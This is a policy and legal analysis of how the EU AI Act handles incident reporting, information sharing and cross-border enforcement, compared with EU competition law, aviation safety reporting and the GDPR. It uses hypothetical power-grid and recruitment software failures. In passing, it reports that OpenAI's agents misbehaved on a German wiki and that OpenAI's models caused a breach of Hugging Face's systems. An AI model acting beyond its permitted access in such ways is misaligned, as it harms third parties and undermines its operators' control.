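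The present rules can miss incidents like the one involving OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. The company's officials had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before it became public, and *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) concludes that the Act did not require them to report it. OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour. A protected channel might have brought the news out sooner. But the company may simply have been busy with the Hugging Face breach, or embarrassed, and a promise from regulators not to fine it would solve neither problem.

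### Why cartel members confess

Competition authorities solved a similar problem with leniency. Only the first cartel member to confess can escape its fine entirely, so each member has a reason to confess before the others. When truck makers in Europe colluded on prices, MAN revealed the cartel to the Commission and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016 the Commission fined four other truck makers a total of €2.93 billion.

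Offering immunity to the first cartel member to confess works because the members cannot trust each other. Each knows that another could confess first, so staying silent becomes riskier as soon as one of them gets nervous. The authority gives up one fine in return for evidence against several companies and the end of a cartel it might never have found. Immunity is often worth having even though the company's customers can still claim compensation.

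Unlike a cartel member seeking leniency, an AI provider usually has no accomplices who might confess first, and its confession would not help the authority fine anyone else. It also has a legal duty to report serious incidents, so immunity would reward it for doing what the law already requires. If a company skipped its safety tests and its software killed someone, it could avoid a fine by reporting the incident on time. Many incidents also involve no breach of the law, so there is no fine to waive.

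Providers of high-risk systems get something much vaguer. Under Article 99(7) of the AI Act, an authority deciding on a fine must consider how it learned of the infringement, in particular whether the company reported it. It must also consider the company's cooperation. But the Act sets no percentage reduction for either, so a company cannot know in advance how much reporting or cooperating will lower its fine.

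AI companies have some reason to report serious incidents promptly, because deployers must also inform the authorities of them. This is the closest equivalent to the race between cartel members to report first. If a patient dies in an incident involving an ambulance service's AI software, the company that supplied the software cannot count on the service to stay silent. Neither has to report near misses, so this pressure doesn't apply to them.

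### Protected reports can still go missing

Protection alone does not guarantee reports. NASA's confidential system for aviation has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined a copy of it that NASA ran for railways. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to take part, because developers compete fiercely and already share little about their models. Labour unions, which help run some of the aviation programmes, are also almost absent from the AI industry.

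Under-reporting persists in European aviation as well. In the survey for the 2021 evaluation, only 45 of 71 respondents believed that the system collected all events that endangered or could endanger safety. Feedback was also poor. At a workshop, 23 of 25 industry representatives said it was unclear what happened to reports after they sent them in. People who never hear back may stop reporting even if they don't fear punishment.

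The threat of enforcement may also prevent incidents. Wei and Heim cite a study of US laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. The study did not compare these laws with a system that kept reports apart from enforcement, so it cannot show which would have worked better. But it suggests that removing the threat of enforcement could lead to more incidents as well as more reports.

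The aviation rules were also written with pilots and mechanics in mind. A pilot who reports a mistake risks their career and has little to gain by hiding a danger from the next crew. Under the AI Act, the reporter is usually a company, which decides how much to spend on testing and when to release a product. Giving the company the same protection would shield the people who made those decisions. If the man in Graz had died because the company never tested its software on local speech, his family would reasonably expect the company to be held accountable, as well as the industry to learn from his death.

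A system would be easier to defend if it protected the dispatcher and the company's engineers when they report near misses, but kept the company liable for serious harm and for concealing it. The AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But that protection may not cover a dispatcher who reports an error that broke no rule, or an engineer who simply made a mistake.

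Keeping incident reports apart from enforcement would not necessarily require a new agency, since aviation regulators can receive protected reports as long as they respect the limits on their use. But an authority would need enough staff to have different people handle reports and enforcement. In a team of a few dozen people, a company would know that the official reading its near-miss reports could also be preparing a fine against it.

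## Whether information would arrive in time and could be used

All three approaches depend on a report reaching someone who can act on it before the next failure. Following one fault through the rules day by day is the easiest way to see whether that would happen.

### One fault in three countries

Suppose that in 2028 a company in Brno, Czechia, starts selling software that decides which districts to disconnect when demand for electricity exceeds supply. Grid operators in Hungary, Slovakia and Romania buy the software, which runs on a general-purpose model from a company in California. On 5 January 2029 the Californian company updates its model, and the software begins to treat low electricity use as a sign that buildings are empty.

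The mistake does different damage in each country. In Hungary, the software predicts little demand from a district and reconnects the whole district at once, causing a surge that destroys a transformer that takes two years to replace. In Slovakia, the mistake leaves a small town without power for nine hours, and a man whose breathing machine runs on mains electricity dies. In Romania, the software keeps cutting off poorer neighbourhoods because people there use less power. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 includes a similar example of a system that cuts power to low-income areas because it uses a proxy for household income.

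Electricity software is high-risk only if it is a safety component. Under the AI Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*), software counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it only improves efficiency. The company in Brno therefore could not avoid the rules by calling its product an optimiser. The Commission was still consulting on guidelines for such cases in June 2026, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. National authorities supervise the software because the AI Office has no exclusive role over AI in critical infrastructure.

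The table assumes that everyone meets the deadlines and that grid operators tell the company in Brno about each problem on the day they discover it.

| Date in 2029 | What happens | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 January | The transformer fails in Hungary | The company in Brno |
| 9 January | The grid operator's 24 hours end | The Hungarian authority |
| 10 January | The company's 2-day limit ends | The Hungarian authority, in more detail |
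| 11 January | Hungary passes the report on | The Commission |
| 16 January | The man dies in Slovakia | The company, then the Slovak authority by 17 January |
| 17 January | Hungary's 7 days to take measures end | Possibly other member states, soon afterwards |
| 22 January | The Romanian operator notices the pattern | The company, then the Romanian authority by 23 January |
| 24 January | The company traces the fault to the model | The Californian company |
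| 26 January | The Californian company's 2-day limit and the 10-day limit for the death end | The AI Office and, in more detail, the Slovak authority |
| 6 February | The 15-day limit for the Romanian cuts ends | The Romanian authority, in more detail |

The Commission hears of the Hungarian failure five days before the man in Slovakia dies, but Article 73 does not expressly require it to warn the Slovak authority.

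The Hungarian authority may have to issue a warning itself. Article 73(8) of the EU AI Act requires it to follow the notification procedures in Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under Article 20 of that regulation, an authority that takes or plans a measure against a dangerous product must notify the Commission if the reasons for the measure or its effects go beyond the authority's own country. The authority sends the notice through the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, now called Safety Gate, and the Commission forwards it to the other member states.

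This procedure starts with a measure, so an incident alone may not trigger it. If the Hungarian authority uses all seven days, the other states learn of the problem around 18 January, two days after the death. If it decides that the transformer was simply old, it may not order a measure, and the other states may hear nothing about the incident. Article 73(11) requires authorities to notify the Commission of incidents on which they have taken no action, but it refers to the same Article 20, which legislators wrote for measures. It is therefore unclear whether the Commission must forward such a notice, and its draft guidance has only the unfinished line about an alert system.

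The Czech authority could visit the company's engineers in an afternoon, but Article 73 gives it no right to a report because the incident did not happen in Czechia. The Omnibus created the reverse problem for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. Only the provider's home state is sure to be told of an incident, so the state where it happened may not be.

The quickest warning could come from the company in Brno, which knows all its customers and must tell them if it has reason to think that the software breaks the rules. But on 8 January it knows of only one broken transformer and can easily blame the grid operator. An alert from an authority is therefore most useful while the provider still doubts that its product is at fault.

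The three failures together may also amount to a widespread infringement, which would cut the deadline for the Romanian report from 15 days to 2. But no one can apply the shorter deadline until someone has connected the failures.

The table also depends on a broad reading of Article 73. The Commission's draft limits reports on AI for electricity supply to breaches of fundamental rights, because other EU laws cover disruptions. Under that draft, the company in Brno would report the cuts in Romania but not the transformer or the death. Grid operators would apparently still have to inform the AI authorities, but the operators know far less about the software than the company does.

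The Act itself exempts only providers that are subject to equivalent duties, and a software company that sells to grid operators may not be. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out that the draft reporting form has a field for reports under other laws. This field would help authorities connect the AI report with the one about the power cut, but only if the company has to send the form.

### What reaches the AI Office about the model

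The AI Office is part of the Commission, so its staff could read the Hungarian notice on 11 January. At that point, however, the notice concerns a product from Brno, and nobody suspects the model.

If its model is one with systemic risk, the Californian company submits a report about it to the AI Office. Under the Code of Practice, the company has two days to report after it learns of the model's role on 24 January. The AI Office receives the report on 26 January, 18 days after the transformer failed. The Act requires the two companies to have a written agreement to give the company in Brno the information and access it needs to comply, but this requirement does not oblige the company in Brno to report incidents to its supplier.

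Identifying the model behind an incident can take days, even when its developer is running it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the breach of its systems on 16 July 2026, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. A company that rents a model over the internet has much less evidence to examine than OpenAI, which had access to its own test.

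Under Article 75(3) of the Act, a national authority can also ask the AI Office for information about the model, but only after making all appropriate efforts to get it itself. The AI Office then has up to 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. If the Hungarian authority asked on 26 January, it might wait until 25 February. The AI Office may have to question the model's developer before replying.

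By then, some of the evidence could be gone. The company in Brno must warn the authorities before it makes changes such as overwriting training data or modifying log files, but this rule does not bind the model's Californian developer. The developer might reverse its update on 25 January for good safety reasons, and investigators could then no longer test the version that failed unless the developer had kept a copy. The Omnibus lets the AI Office order companies to retain data, but only for AI systems under its exclusive supervision, which do not include the grid software.

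A central enforcement office would shorten parts of this process. It would have both the Hungarian and the Slovak reports by 17 January and could question both companies without going through another authority. But to prevent the death, it would have had to warn Slovakia between 11 and 16 January, when it had only one report about a transformer. It could do that only if it routinely sent every report to each country that used the software, which a network could also do.

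A protected database on the aviation model would also have been too slow, because aviation authorities have 30 days to add a report. But it could have recorded a near miss if, for instance, a grid operator had noticed the fault on 6 January and overridden the software before anything broke.

### The same events on the ECN's timetable

A competition authority would have moved much more slowly. Suppose the Hungarian authority received the grid operator's complaint on 9 January, studied it for five weeks, and sent the company a formal request for information on 12 February. Under the ECN's rules, it would not have to notify the Commission until about then, and the Slovak and Romanian authorities would hear of the case at about the same time.

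The authorities would then normally have until about 12 April to settle who should act. The company's answers could take longer. *Evaluating EU antitrust procedures* (2024), an account of the Commission's evaluation by the law firm Linklaters, reports that companies often take 40 to 90 days to answer the Commission's orders for information. In this case, the answers would arrive between 24 March and 13 May. Under the draft guidance on Article 73, AI providers are expected to respond to authorities within 24 hours.

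Competition authorities can act sooner through interim measures. The Commission must show "serious and irreparable damage to competition", but Linklaters notes that 12 national authorities have an easier test. In Austria, apparent evidence of an infringement is enough, regardless of harm. Some authorities could act quickly in an emergency, but they would inform the rest of the network only afterwards.

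These delays are tolerable in a case about a cartel that has raised the price of stairlifts for ten years, but they would be dangerous in one about software that decides whose power to cut. An AI network would have to drop the ECN's two-month period for allocating cases, at least for emergency measures, and let every authority protect people in its own country while the authorities work out which of them should lead.

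The ECN is better at telling all its members about cases that have already started. If AI authorities shared the company's report of 10 January just as routinely, the Slovak authority could read it by the next day. The Slovak grid operator would then have five days to switch to manual control.

### The early warning system

The ECN's closest equivalent to incident reporting is its early warning system. After national authorities treated hotel booking sites differently, the ECN (2017) announced that its members could now discuss, "at the earliest possible stage", ongoing cases that raised new issues. The system was also meant to help members allocate new kinds of cross-border cases early, or coordinate them if several authorities were already involved.

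Suppose the Dutch authority takes on its first case about AI agents that set prices for competing shops. It can alert the other authorities while it is still working out whether their pricing broke the law. If the Belgian authority has a similar complaint, the two can compare their reasoning before either commits itself publicly, which is easier than reconciling two finished decisions.

Authorities have used the system sparingly. Linklaters puts the number of early warnings at 65 since 2016, or about eight a year. That figure does not show how many led an authority to change its plans or leave a case to another. The evaluation still called for better coordination, so the system has evidently not solved the problem.

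An early warning also depends on an official recognising that a case is new. On 9 January the Hungarian authority knows of a burnt-out transformer, which is a familiar problem. The failure looks unusual only when compared with those in Slovakia and Romania. An AI network would therefore have to share reports that seem ordinary and handle far more than eight a year.

The evaluation also found that it is hard to decide how widely to share information about a case. Telling the whole network "may undermine the outcome of an investigation", while telling too few members can cause coordination problems later. Cartel investigators often rely on surprise. If officials in 27 countries know about a planned inspection, one careless remark could give the companies time to delete their emails.

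Secrecy matters less for most AI incidents than for competition cases, because the provider wrote the report and already knows about it. But a detailed report on power grid software could show an attacker how to black out a city, and it could leak from any of about 2,000 authorities in Europe. A leak could also warn a company that an authority suspected it of hiding earlier failures and planned to search its offices. Both risks would be smaller if every authority received a short alert with the product, the version, the type of failure and any precautions, and only those working on the case saw the logs and inspection plans.

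Companies complain that they can't see enough of what authorities tell each other. Linklaters wants companies to be able to trace and challenge contacts within the ECN, including the reasons for moving a case to another authority. According to the evaluation, however, authorities would speak less openly if these exchanges did not stay confidential.

The European Parliament and Council made a similar choice for the AI Office. A company facing a fine over an AI system the Office supervises can negotiate access to the Office's file, but not to the Office's correspondence with national authorities. This lets officials share early doubts without worrying that the company will use them in court. But if one authority passes on a mistaken suspicion, the company may never find out where it came from.

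### Using another authority's evidence

Suppose the Hungarian authority has obtained the software's logs, and the Slovak authority wants to use them to fine the company in Brno over the man's death. In competition law, Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 would let the Slovak authority use the logs as evidence, within limits that protect companies and individuals, but the AI Act has no equivalent.

The nearest provision is Article 78, which mainly protects secrets. It requires authorities to keep source code and trade secrets confidential and to request only the data they strictly need, but it does not prevent them from exchanging information or issuing warnings. The market surveillance regulation also lets authorities use any document or finding as evidence in their investigations. The Slovak authority could therefore probably rely on the Hungarian logs to take the software off the market.

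It is less clear whether the logs could support a fine. Member states set their own rules on penalties under the AI Act, and neither the Act nor the market surveillance regulation appears to settle what happens if Hungarian officials obtained evidence in a way that Slovak law forbids. In competition cases, Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 deals with part of this problem by setting conditions for using exchanged evidence against individuals. Without similar conditions for AI incidents, a Slovak court might have to decide the question in the first contested case.

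Article 78 also requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. If the Hungarian authority closed its case in March, it might delete the logs while the Romanian authority was still working out why poorer neighbourhoods had lost power. The Romanian authority should therefore ask for a copy early, but it can only do that if it knows about the Hungarian case.

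Information about the model is subject to further restrictions. Under Article 75(3), the AI Office decides which information is relevant to the authority requesting it, and Article 78 requires that authority to keep it confidential. The three authorities could probably share one answer, since Article 78 allows exchanges between them, but the Act doesn't say so directly. They might each send a request to be safe, and the AI Office would then have to answer the same questions three times.

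The Omnibus has a clearer rule for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision. Information that the AI Office collects about them with its new powers "shall be used only for the purpose of this Regulation". In one respect this rule permits wider use than Article 12, which limits exchanged evidence to the subject for which the sender collected it. If the AI Office investigated a chatbot's medical advice and found that the chatbot also manipulated children, the documents it collected could apparently support a second case under the AI Act.

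The rule is less helpful when the second case falls under another law. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the Commission may use information from an AI Act case under the Digital Services Act, or the other way round, only if the company agrees. A company is unlikely to agree if the documents would help prove a second infringement.

Authorities that protect fundamental rights have better access. Under the amended Article 77, Romania's equality body could ask the Romanian market surveillance authority for any documents about the power cuts that it needed for its work. The market surveillance authority would have to provide them without undue delay, obtaining them from the company or the grid operator if necessary. However, the article does not give the equality body direct access to the logs in Hungary.

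### What a database could fix and what needs legislation

A better reporting form would solve some of these problems. The Commission could ask companies to state the underlying model, its version, the date of its last update and every country where customers use the system. Staff who received the Hungarian and Slovak reports could then see quickly that both concerned the same product and the same recent update.

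Authorities also have a shared database for product checks, ICSMS, where they record test results, corrective action and reports of injuries. The Commission could add AI incident reports to it, or build a separate register that notified every authority as soon as a report arrived. It could also forward reports to all the national contact points without a new law, since Article 78 allows for warnings.

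Current law allows two other improvements. The AI Office can recommend standard contract terms for companies that build high-risk systems on someone else's model, which could require them to tell the model's supplier about serious incidents within a day. The Commission could also narrow the infrastructure exemption in its final guidance, so that a software company without equivalent reporting duties would have to report the transformer and the death.

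But a database works only if people use it. In aviation, some countries entered reports without alerting the states concerned, and AI authorities could do the same. Legislation could require them to share every serious incident within 24 hours with the provider's home state and every country where the system is used. If a report goes to the AI Office first, the legislation could require the office to inform the states where the harm occurred as well as the provider's home state.

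Legislation would also be needed to shorten the 30-day limit for information about models, to extend the duty to preserve evidence to the companies that develop them, and to set a rule on when one authority's evidence can support another's fine. Competition authorities have had such a rule since their network began in 2004, but legislators did not add one for national AI authorities when they amended the AI Act in 2026.

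## Who takes a cross-border case, and whether decisions agree

Even if every authority learns of a fault on the same day, someone has to decide which of them will investigate. Suppose a company in Vilnius sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers in eight other member states use it. After an update in March 2029, the software starts ranking people with career gaps lower, which mostly affects women returning from maternity leave. The company built the software on another firm's model, so national authorities, not the AI Office, supervise it.

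Under the ECN's rules, any affected authority could open a case, and the network would then discuss who should keep it. If an incident affected eight countries, the Commission would be particularly well placed to take the case. If it declined, one or more national authorities could act.

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, the data protection authority in the country where a company has its main establishment leads cross-border cases. The Lithuanian authority would lead this case because the company's main establishment is in Vilnius, even though no applicant in Lithuania lost out on a job.

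Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the company reports to the authorities of the eight states where applicants lost out. Each can open its own case, and none is the lead authority. The Lithuanian authority, whose officials could most easily visit the company, receives no report from it.

| | ECN | One-stop shop | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several states are affected | The authorities agree who acts, or the Commission does | The authority in the company's home state leads | Each affected state's authority can act |
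| The chosen authority does nothing | Another authority or the Commission can open a case | Others can usually order only temporary measures | Others can act in their own markets |
| Authorities disagree | They talk, and the Commission can take over | A board of all the authorities takes a binding vote | The Commission rules on a contested measure |

Lawyers who deal with flexible allocation have mixed views of it. Steppe and colleagues asked 193 lawyers about allocation and cooperation in the ECN, and 53% were positive overall while 31% were negative. More than a third complained of a lack of transparency, often because they could not tell why a case had gone to a particular authority. Almost a tenth suspected that non-legal considerations sometimes played a part.

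A few of these lawyers wanted objective criteria like those for mergers, where the companies' turnover determines whether the Commission or national authorities review a deal. The two never review it at the same time. Such a rule is predictable, but turnover has little to do with where an AI system has gone wrong.

### The hotel booking cases

The ECN's best-known disagreement concerned Booking.com, which lists hotels and charges them a commission on each booking. Its contracts contained price parity clauses, which can be broad or narrow. Under a broad clause, a hotel that charges €100 a night on Booking.com can't offer the room for €95 anywhere else. Under a narrow clause, it can charge €95 on a rival booking site but not on its own website.

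Broad clauses make it hard for a new booking site to compete by charging hotels a lower commission, because the hotels can't pass the saving on to guests. Narrow clauses are easier to defend, because without them travellers could find a hotel on Booking.com and then book more cheaply on the hotel's own site, leaving Booking.com without a commission.

Ten national authorities investigated online hotel bookings. According to Slaughter and May's *Online hotel bookings* (2015), the ECN chose the French, Italian and Swedish authorities to lead jointly, on the understanding that the others would not duplicate their work. The Commission coordinated a working group for everyone interested. On 21 April 2015 the three authorities announced that they had accepted identical commitments from Booking.com. The company would drop its broad clauses but could keep narrow ones.

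The German authority disagreed. It had prohibited the broad clauses of another booking site, HRS, in 2013, and in December 2015 it prohibited Booking.com's narrow clauses as well. A spokesperson had explained earlier that year that market conditions differed between countries and that the authorities were using different legal tools.

Slaughter and May, the law firm acting for Booking.com, found this unconvincing because Booking.com was the leading site in all four countries and had only two significant competitors in each. The firm had an interest in making that argument, but the authorities had examined much the same contract terms under the same treaty article, and hotels in Munich and Milan still ended up with different rights.

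The firm also pointed out that the Commission could take the case away from the German authority. The Network Notice reserves this power for certain situations, including conflicting decisions. The Commission left the case with the German authority and joined ten national authorities in studying the effects of the different measures.

According to EUbusiness' *Online hotel booking under EU scrutiny* (2017), the authorities sent questionnaires in 2016 to a sample of 16,000 hotels in ten member states, 20 online travel agents, 11 price comparison sites and 19 large hotel chains. The results suggested that both approaches, allowing only narrow parity clauses and banning all parity clauses, had generally improved competition and given consumers more choice.

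The heads of the ECN concluded in February 2017 that both approaches "go in the right direction", and agreed to look at the sector again later. Slaughter and May's *Dealing with divergence* calls the exercise the first major joint investigation by national authorities and the Commission, and a possible model for the future. The exercise gave the authorities a common set of facts, but their disagreement over narrow clauses remained as it had been in 2015.

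By then, national parliaments had passed their own laws. *What Is 'Competition Law'?* (Franck and Stock, 2020) describes how France banned all price parity clauses in hotel bookings in 2015, shortly after its competition authority had accepted narrow ones. Austria followed in 2016, Italy in 2017 and Belgium in 2018. Two of the three countries whose authorities had led the joint case overrode its result within about two years.

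Courts took longer, with a Düsseldorf court overturning the German prohibition in 2019 and Germany's Federal Court of Justice restoring it in 2021. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that neither kind of clause escapes Article 101 merely because a booking site says it needs the clause to run its service, but it did not decide whether the clauses were illegal. Two months earlier, the Spanish authority had fined Booking.com €413 million for abusing its dominant position, partly through its terms for hotels.

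The Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the largest online platforms, set a common rule by banning platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers from using either kind of clause. Booking.com had to comply from 14 November 2024, nine and a half years after the first commitments.

The cases are famous partly because they seem unusual. About 9% of the lawyers Steppe and colleagues interviewed complained of inconsistent decisions, and parity clauses were the only example they gave. Even so, a similar disagreement over the recruitment software would be worse than one over hotel prices. If Germany banned the software and Spain did not, women in Spain would keep missing out on jobs because of a fault that German officials had already found.

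### Why the Commission rarely takes over

National authorities must notify the Commission of their draft decisions, which gives the Commission a last chance to prevent a conflict. According to the European Commission's *Regional Competition Agreements* (2018), they had done so in 1,031 cases by the end of 2017. The Commission had not taken over a case in response to any of these drafts, and no later example seems to have become public.

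This count leaves out cases that the Commission opened as part of its own enforcement work, not because it objected to a draft.

The Commission analyses every draft and comments on many of them. It mostly gives advice on technical points and rarely suggests that an authority reconsider an allegation. In *Ten Years of Antitrust Enforcement under Regulation 1/2003* (2014), the European Commission said that it had not needed to go further because national practice had been broadly coherent and early discussions were more efficient. It repeated this explanation almost word for word in 2018, even though the German prohibition had come in the meantime. The Commission evidently considers a system coherent even if it contains an open split of this kind.

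There are probably practical reasons too. If the Commission takes over a nearly finished case, it must use its own staff to complete the work and keep working with the authority it has just overruled. The European Commission's *Summary report of NCA feedback on the evaluation of Regulations 1/2003* (2024) also records a concern that authorities may hesitate to commit staff to a case they expect the Commission to take over. Using the power often could therefore weaken the network. But if the Commission never uses it, the power does little to deter an authority determined to depart from the network's approach.

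### What a takeover covers

The power is also limited in scope. The Court of Justice's 2021 *Slovak Telekom* judgment concerned a telecoms company that had faced two cases. The Slovak authority fined it about €17 million for conduct that included its pricing of telephone and dial-up internet services. The Commission opened a case about its broadband services in April 2009 and later fined it as well. The company argued that the Slovak authority lost its competence as soon as the Commission opened its case.

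The Court disagreed, holding that a national authority loses competence only when the Commission is investigating the same company for the same conduct, in the same product and geographic markets and over the same period. Telephone and dial-up services were different products from broadband, so both cases could go ahead.

The Commission can also leave a country out when it opens a case. In November 2020 it began investigating how Amazon chose which sellers to display most prominently, but it excluded Italy, where the national authority was already looking into similar conduct. Amazon challenged the exclusion because it wanted the Commission's case to cover Italy too, which would have ended the Italian case. The EU courts rejected the challenge as inadmissible.

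A takeover power for AI would need similar boundaries. If the AI Office took over the case about career gaps, the Italian authority should probably still be able to act on a separate fault, such as the software failing to read Italian diplomas. But if both faults came from the same badly chosen training data, the two authorities would be investigating much the same mistake. Investigators may not know whether the faults share a cause when the AI Office has to define its case.

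### How the one-stop shop settles disputes

The GDPR gives the other authorities a say before the lead authority decides. Suppose a Danish company with users across the EU has mishandled their data. The Danish authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the French authority objects that the fine is too low, it must give reasons. The Danish authority can revise its draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together all the national data protection authorities.

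The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the matter is complex. If it still has not decided, it has two more weeks to do so by a simple majority. Its decision binds the Danish authority, which must adopt a final decision within a month. A dispute should therefore end between three and four and a half months after the draft. With such a board in 2015, the competition authorities could have voted on narrow parity clauses.

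The procedure's weakness is that it starts with a draft decision. If the Danish authority never finishes one, the other authorities have nothing to object to, and they normally can't decide the case themselves. This is the main complaint about the authority in Ireland, where several of the largest technology companies have their EU headquarters.

In an emergency, another authority can order measures in its own territory for up to three months and ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. The Norwegian authority, which belongs to the system through the European Economic Area, used this procedure in 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertising without a valid legal basis. That October, the Board extended the ban to the whole area.

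The one-stop shop also depends on the company having a main establishment in the EU. OpenAI had none in March 2023, when the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. With no lead authority, the Italian authority could act on its own, but other authorities were also free to open cases, so the Board set up a task force to coordinate them. Many AI companies have their headquarters outside Europe, so a rule that assigns cases by company address would need to cover companies with no establishment in the EU.

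Regulation 2025/2518 is meant to speed up the procedure. From 2 April 2027, the lead authority will generally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, or 12 months under a simpler procedure for straightforward cases. It can extend the 15 months by up to 12 more if the case is especially complex. Authorities will also apply the same rules for accepting complaints, and can close some cases early if the company has already fixed the problem.

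Another change requires the lead authority to send the others a summary of the key issues early on, so that they can comment on what it plans to investigate before there is a draft. In the Danish case, the French authority could point out at the start that the investigation ignored children's data. At present, it might discover this only when it reads the draft.

These fixes are sensible, but they are meant for long investigations. With a full extension and a dispute before the Board, a case could still take more than two and a half years. The regulation also doesn't appear to transfer a case to another authority if the lead authority misses its deadline.

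### A national case under the AI Act

The AI Act has no equivalent of the takeover power for high-risk systems under national supervision. If the Spanish authority investigates the recruitment software too slowly, the AI Office can offer support and propose a joint investigation, but it can't take over the case. The Commission could take Spain to the Court of Justice for failing to apply the Act, but that would take years, and the case would concern Spain's conduct rather than the software.

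EU market surveillance law lets the Spanish authority ask the Lithuanian one to act against the company if Spain can't end the problem itself. The Lithuanian authority must act without delay unless it has grounds to refuse, for instance because Spain has sent too little information. This goes further than the ECN's rules, which let authorities ask each other to search offices but not to prohibit a company's conduct.

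The Act is also better than competition law at settling disputes over national bans, because Articles 79 and 81 require the Commission to rule on a contested ban. If the same procedure had applied to hotel bookings, France could have objected to the German prohibition by March 2016, the Commission would have had to decide by about June, and every country would have had to follow the decision.

But the procedure can't help if no authority orders a ban. It also doesn't cover fines, so two authorities that agree a product is dangerous can still disagree about how much to fine the company.

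Marcelin contrasts this arrangement with the GDPR, which requires authorities to cooperate in cross-border cases, and reports that researchers worry the AI Act could be enforced unevenly.

### Punishing a company twice

Even if eight authorities can open a case about the same update, they may not all be able to fine the company. EU law forbids authorities to prosecute or punish someone twice for the same offence, and this also protects companies facing heavy administrative fines. Two judgments of March 2022 explain how the rule applies when more than one authority is involved.

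*Nordzucker* concerned two German sugar producers that had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. In a 2006 phone call, a Südzucker manager complained to Nordzucker that one of its subsidiaries was selling sugar in Austria. The German authority fined Südzucker €195.5 million in 2014 and mentioned the call in its decision. The Austrian authority also wanted to pursue the companies over the effects in Austria.

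The Court of Justice held that the Austrian case could continue if the German decision had not punished the cartel for its effects in Austria. Otherwise, a second case would be unlawful, because both authorities would be enforcing the same rules for the same purpose. The German decision's mention of the phone call was not enough to show that it covered those effects.

In *bpost*, two Belgian authorities had fined the national postal company over the same discount system under different laws. The postal regulator fined it for discrimination, but a court later annulled that fine. The competition authority fined it for abuse of dominance. The Court held that two sets of proceedings are allowed only if the law makes it predictable that both could happen, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalty is proportionate.

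The Court applied these conditions across borders in its *Volkswagen* judgment of 2023. Italy had fined the company over the emissions scandal, and a German fine of €1 billion then became final. If both fines concerned the same facts, the Italian fine could not be upheld, because the authorities had apparently not coordinated their cases.

National competition authorities told the European Commission that situations like *bpost* were not yet very common. Some wanted new legislation or guidance on cooperation with other regulators, while others feared this would weaken cooperation within the ECN. Companies are more worried. ICLE, a law and economics research organisation, argues that overlapping national and EU rules multiply costs and raise the problem of double punishment, and cites Booking.com as one example.

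Whether a second authority can also fine a company over an AI incident depends on how the first describes the offence. If the Italian authority fines the company in Vilnius for the software's treatment of applicants in Italy, Spain can probably fine it for what happened in Spain. But if the Italian authority fines it for failing to test the update before release, the offence is a single failure with effects in eight countries. An Italian fine of €50,000 could then prevent the other seven authorities from imposing a larger one, at least if the Italian decision covers the effects abroad.

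The AI Act gives little guidance on when several authorities may fine a company for the same conduct. Under Article 99(7), an authority setting a fine must consider whether other authorities have already fined the company for "the same infringement", or under other laws for the same conduct. This seems to allow for several fines, but *Nordzucker* would rule some of them out. Authorities could avoid most of these conflicts by agreeing early on which territories each decision will cover, as competition authorities do when they run parallel cases.

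The risk is greater when different laws apply. An equality body, a data protection authority and a market surveillance authority could all pursue the recruitment software. Under *bpost* they would have to coordinate, but they belong to separate networks and no one is responsible for coordinating them.

### A rule for faults in many countries

For the first few days after an incident, the AI Act's rule is the best of the three. The Spanish authority should be told about harm in Spain and be able to suspend the software there without waiting for permission. The ECN would also allow this in principle, but its two-month period for allocating cases is too long for an emergency.

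The rule works less well for investigating the cause, because eight authorities would duplicate each other's work. One needs to lead, and it has to be chosen automatically because there is no time to negotiate. The choice could be based on the company's address, which is known from the start, while the full list of affected countries may take weeks to establish.

That favours the home authority as the default lead for the technical investigation, as in EU medical device law. But Lithuania may be reluctant to act against a successful Lithuanian company, so an automatic lead is acceptable only if other authorities can quickly take over the case.

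A sensible rule would give the home authority perhaps two weeks to show that it is investigating and to share a plan. If it failed to do both, or if a majority of the affected authorities objected to the plan, the case would pass to the AI Office. For companies without an EU establishment, the authority that received the first report could lead. The deadlines are debatable, but the transfer should not depend on the Commission deciding to overrule a national authority, because it has been very unwilling to do that in competition law.

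It makes more sense to reserve the AI Office for cases in which the home authority fails, though legislators would have to give it the power to take these cases. Sending it every case with more than three affected states from the start would be simpler, but would burden a small office with many cases that a competent national authority could handle.

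## What national courts can add

An authority can take faulty software off the market and fine the company behind it, but the fine goes into public funds. People harmed by the software usually have to go to court for compensation.

Suppose that in 2029 the ambulance software in Graz classifies a woman's slurred speech as drunkenness and ranks her call low. She is having a stroke, and the delay leaves her unable to walk. She can complain to an Austrian authority, but she needs a judgment or a settlement to pay for her care.

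### How courts fit into the competition network

National courts apply Articles 101 and 102 directly, and the European Commission's *Application of antitrust law by national courts* describes several roles for them. A care home that overpaid for stairlifts because of a cartel can sue the cartel's members for the difference. Courts also hear companies' appeals against decisions by national competition authorities, and in a few countries, such as Finland, a court rather than the authority imposes the fine.

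Judges are independent, so the Commission can't take a case away from them as it can from a national competition authority. Article 15 of Regulation 1/2003 instead lets a judge ask the Commission for information it holds or for a non-binding opinion on how the competition rules apply. Under Article R490-6 of the French Commercial Code, the judge first invites the parties to comment, then pauses the case until the opinion arrives or a time limit runs out.

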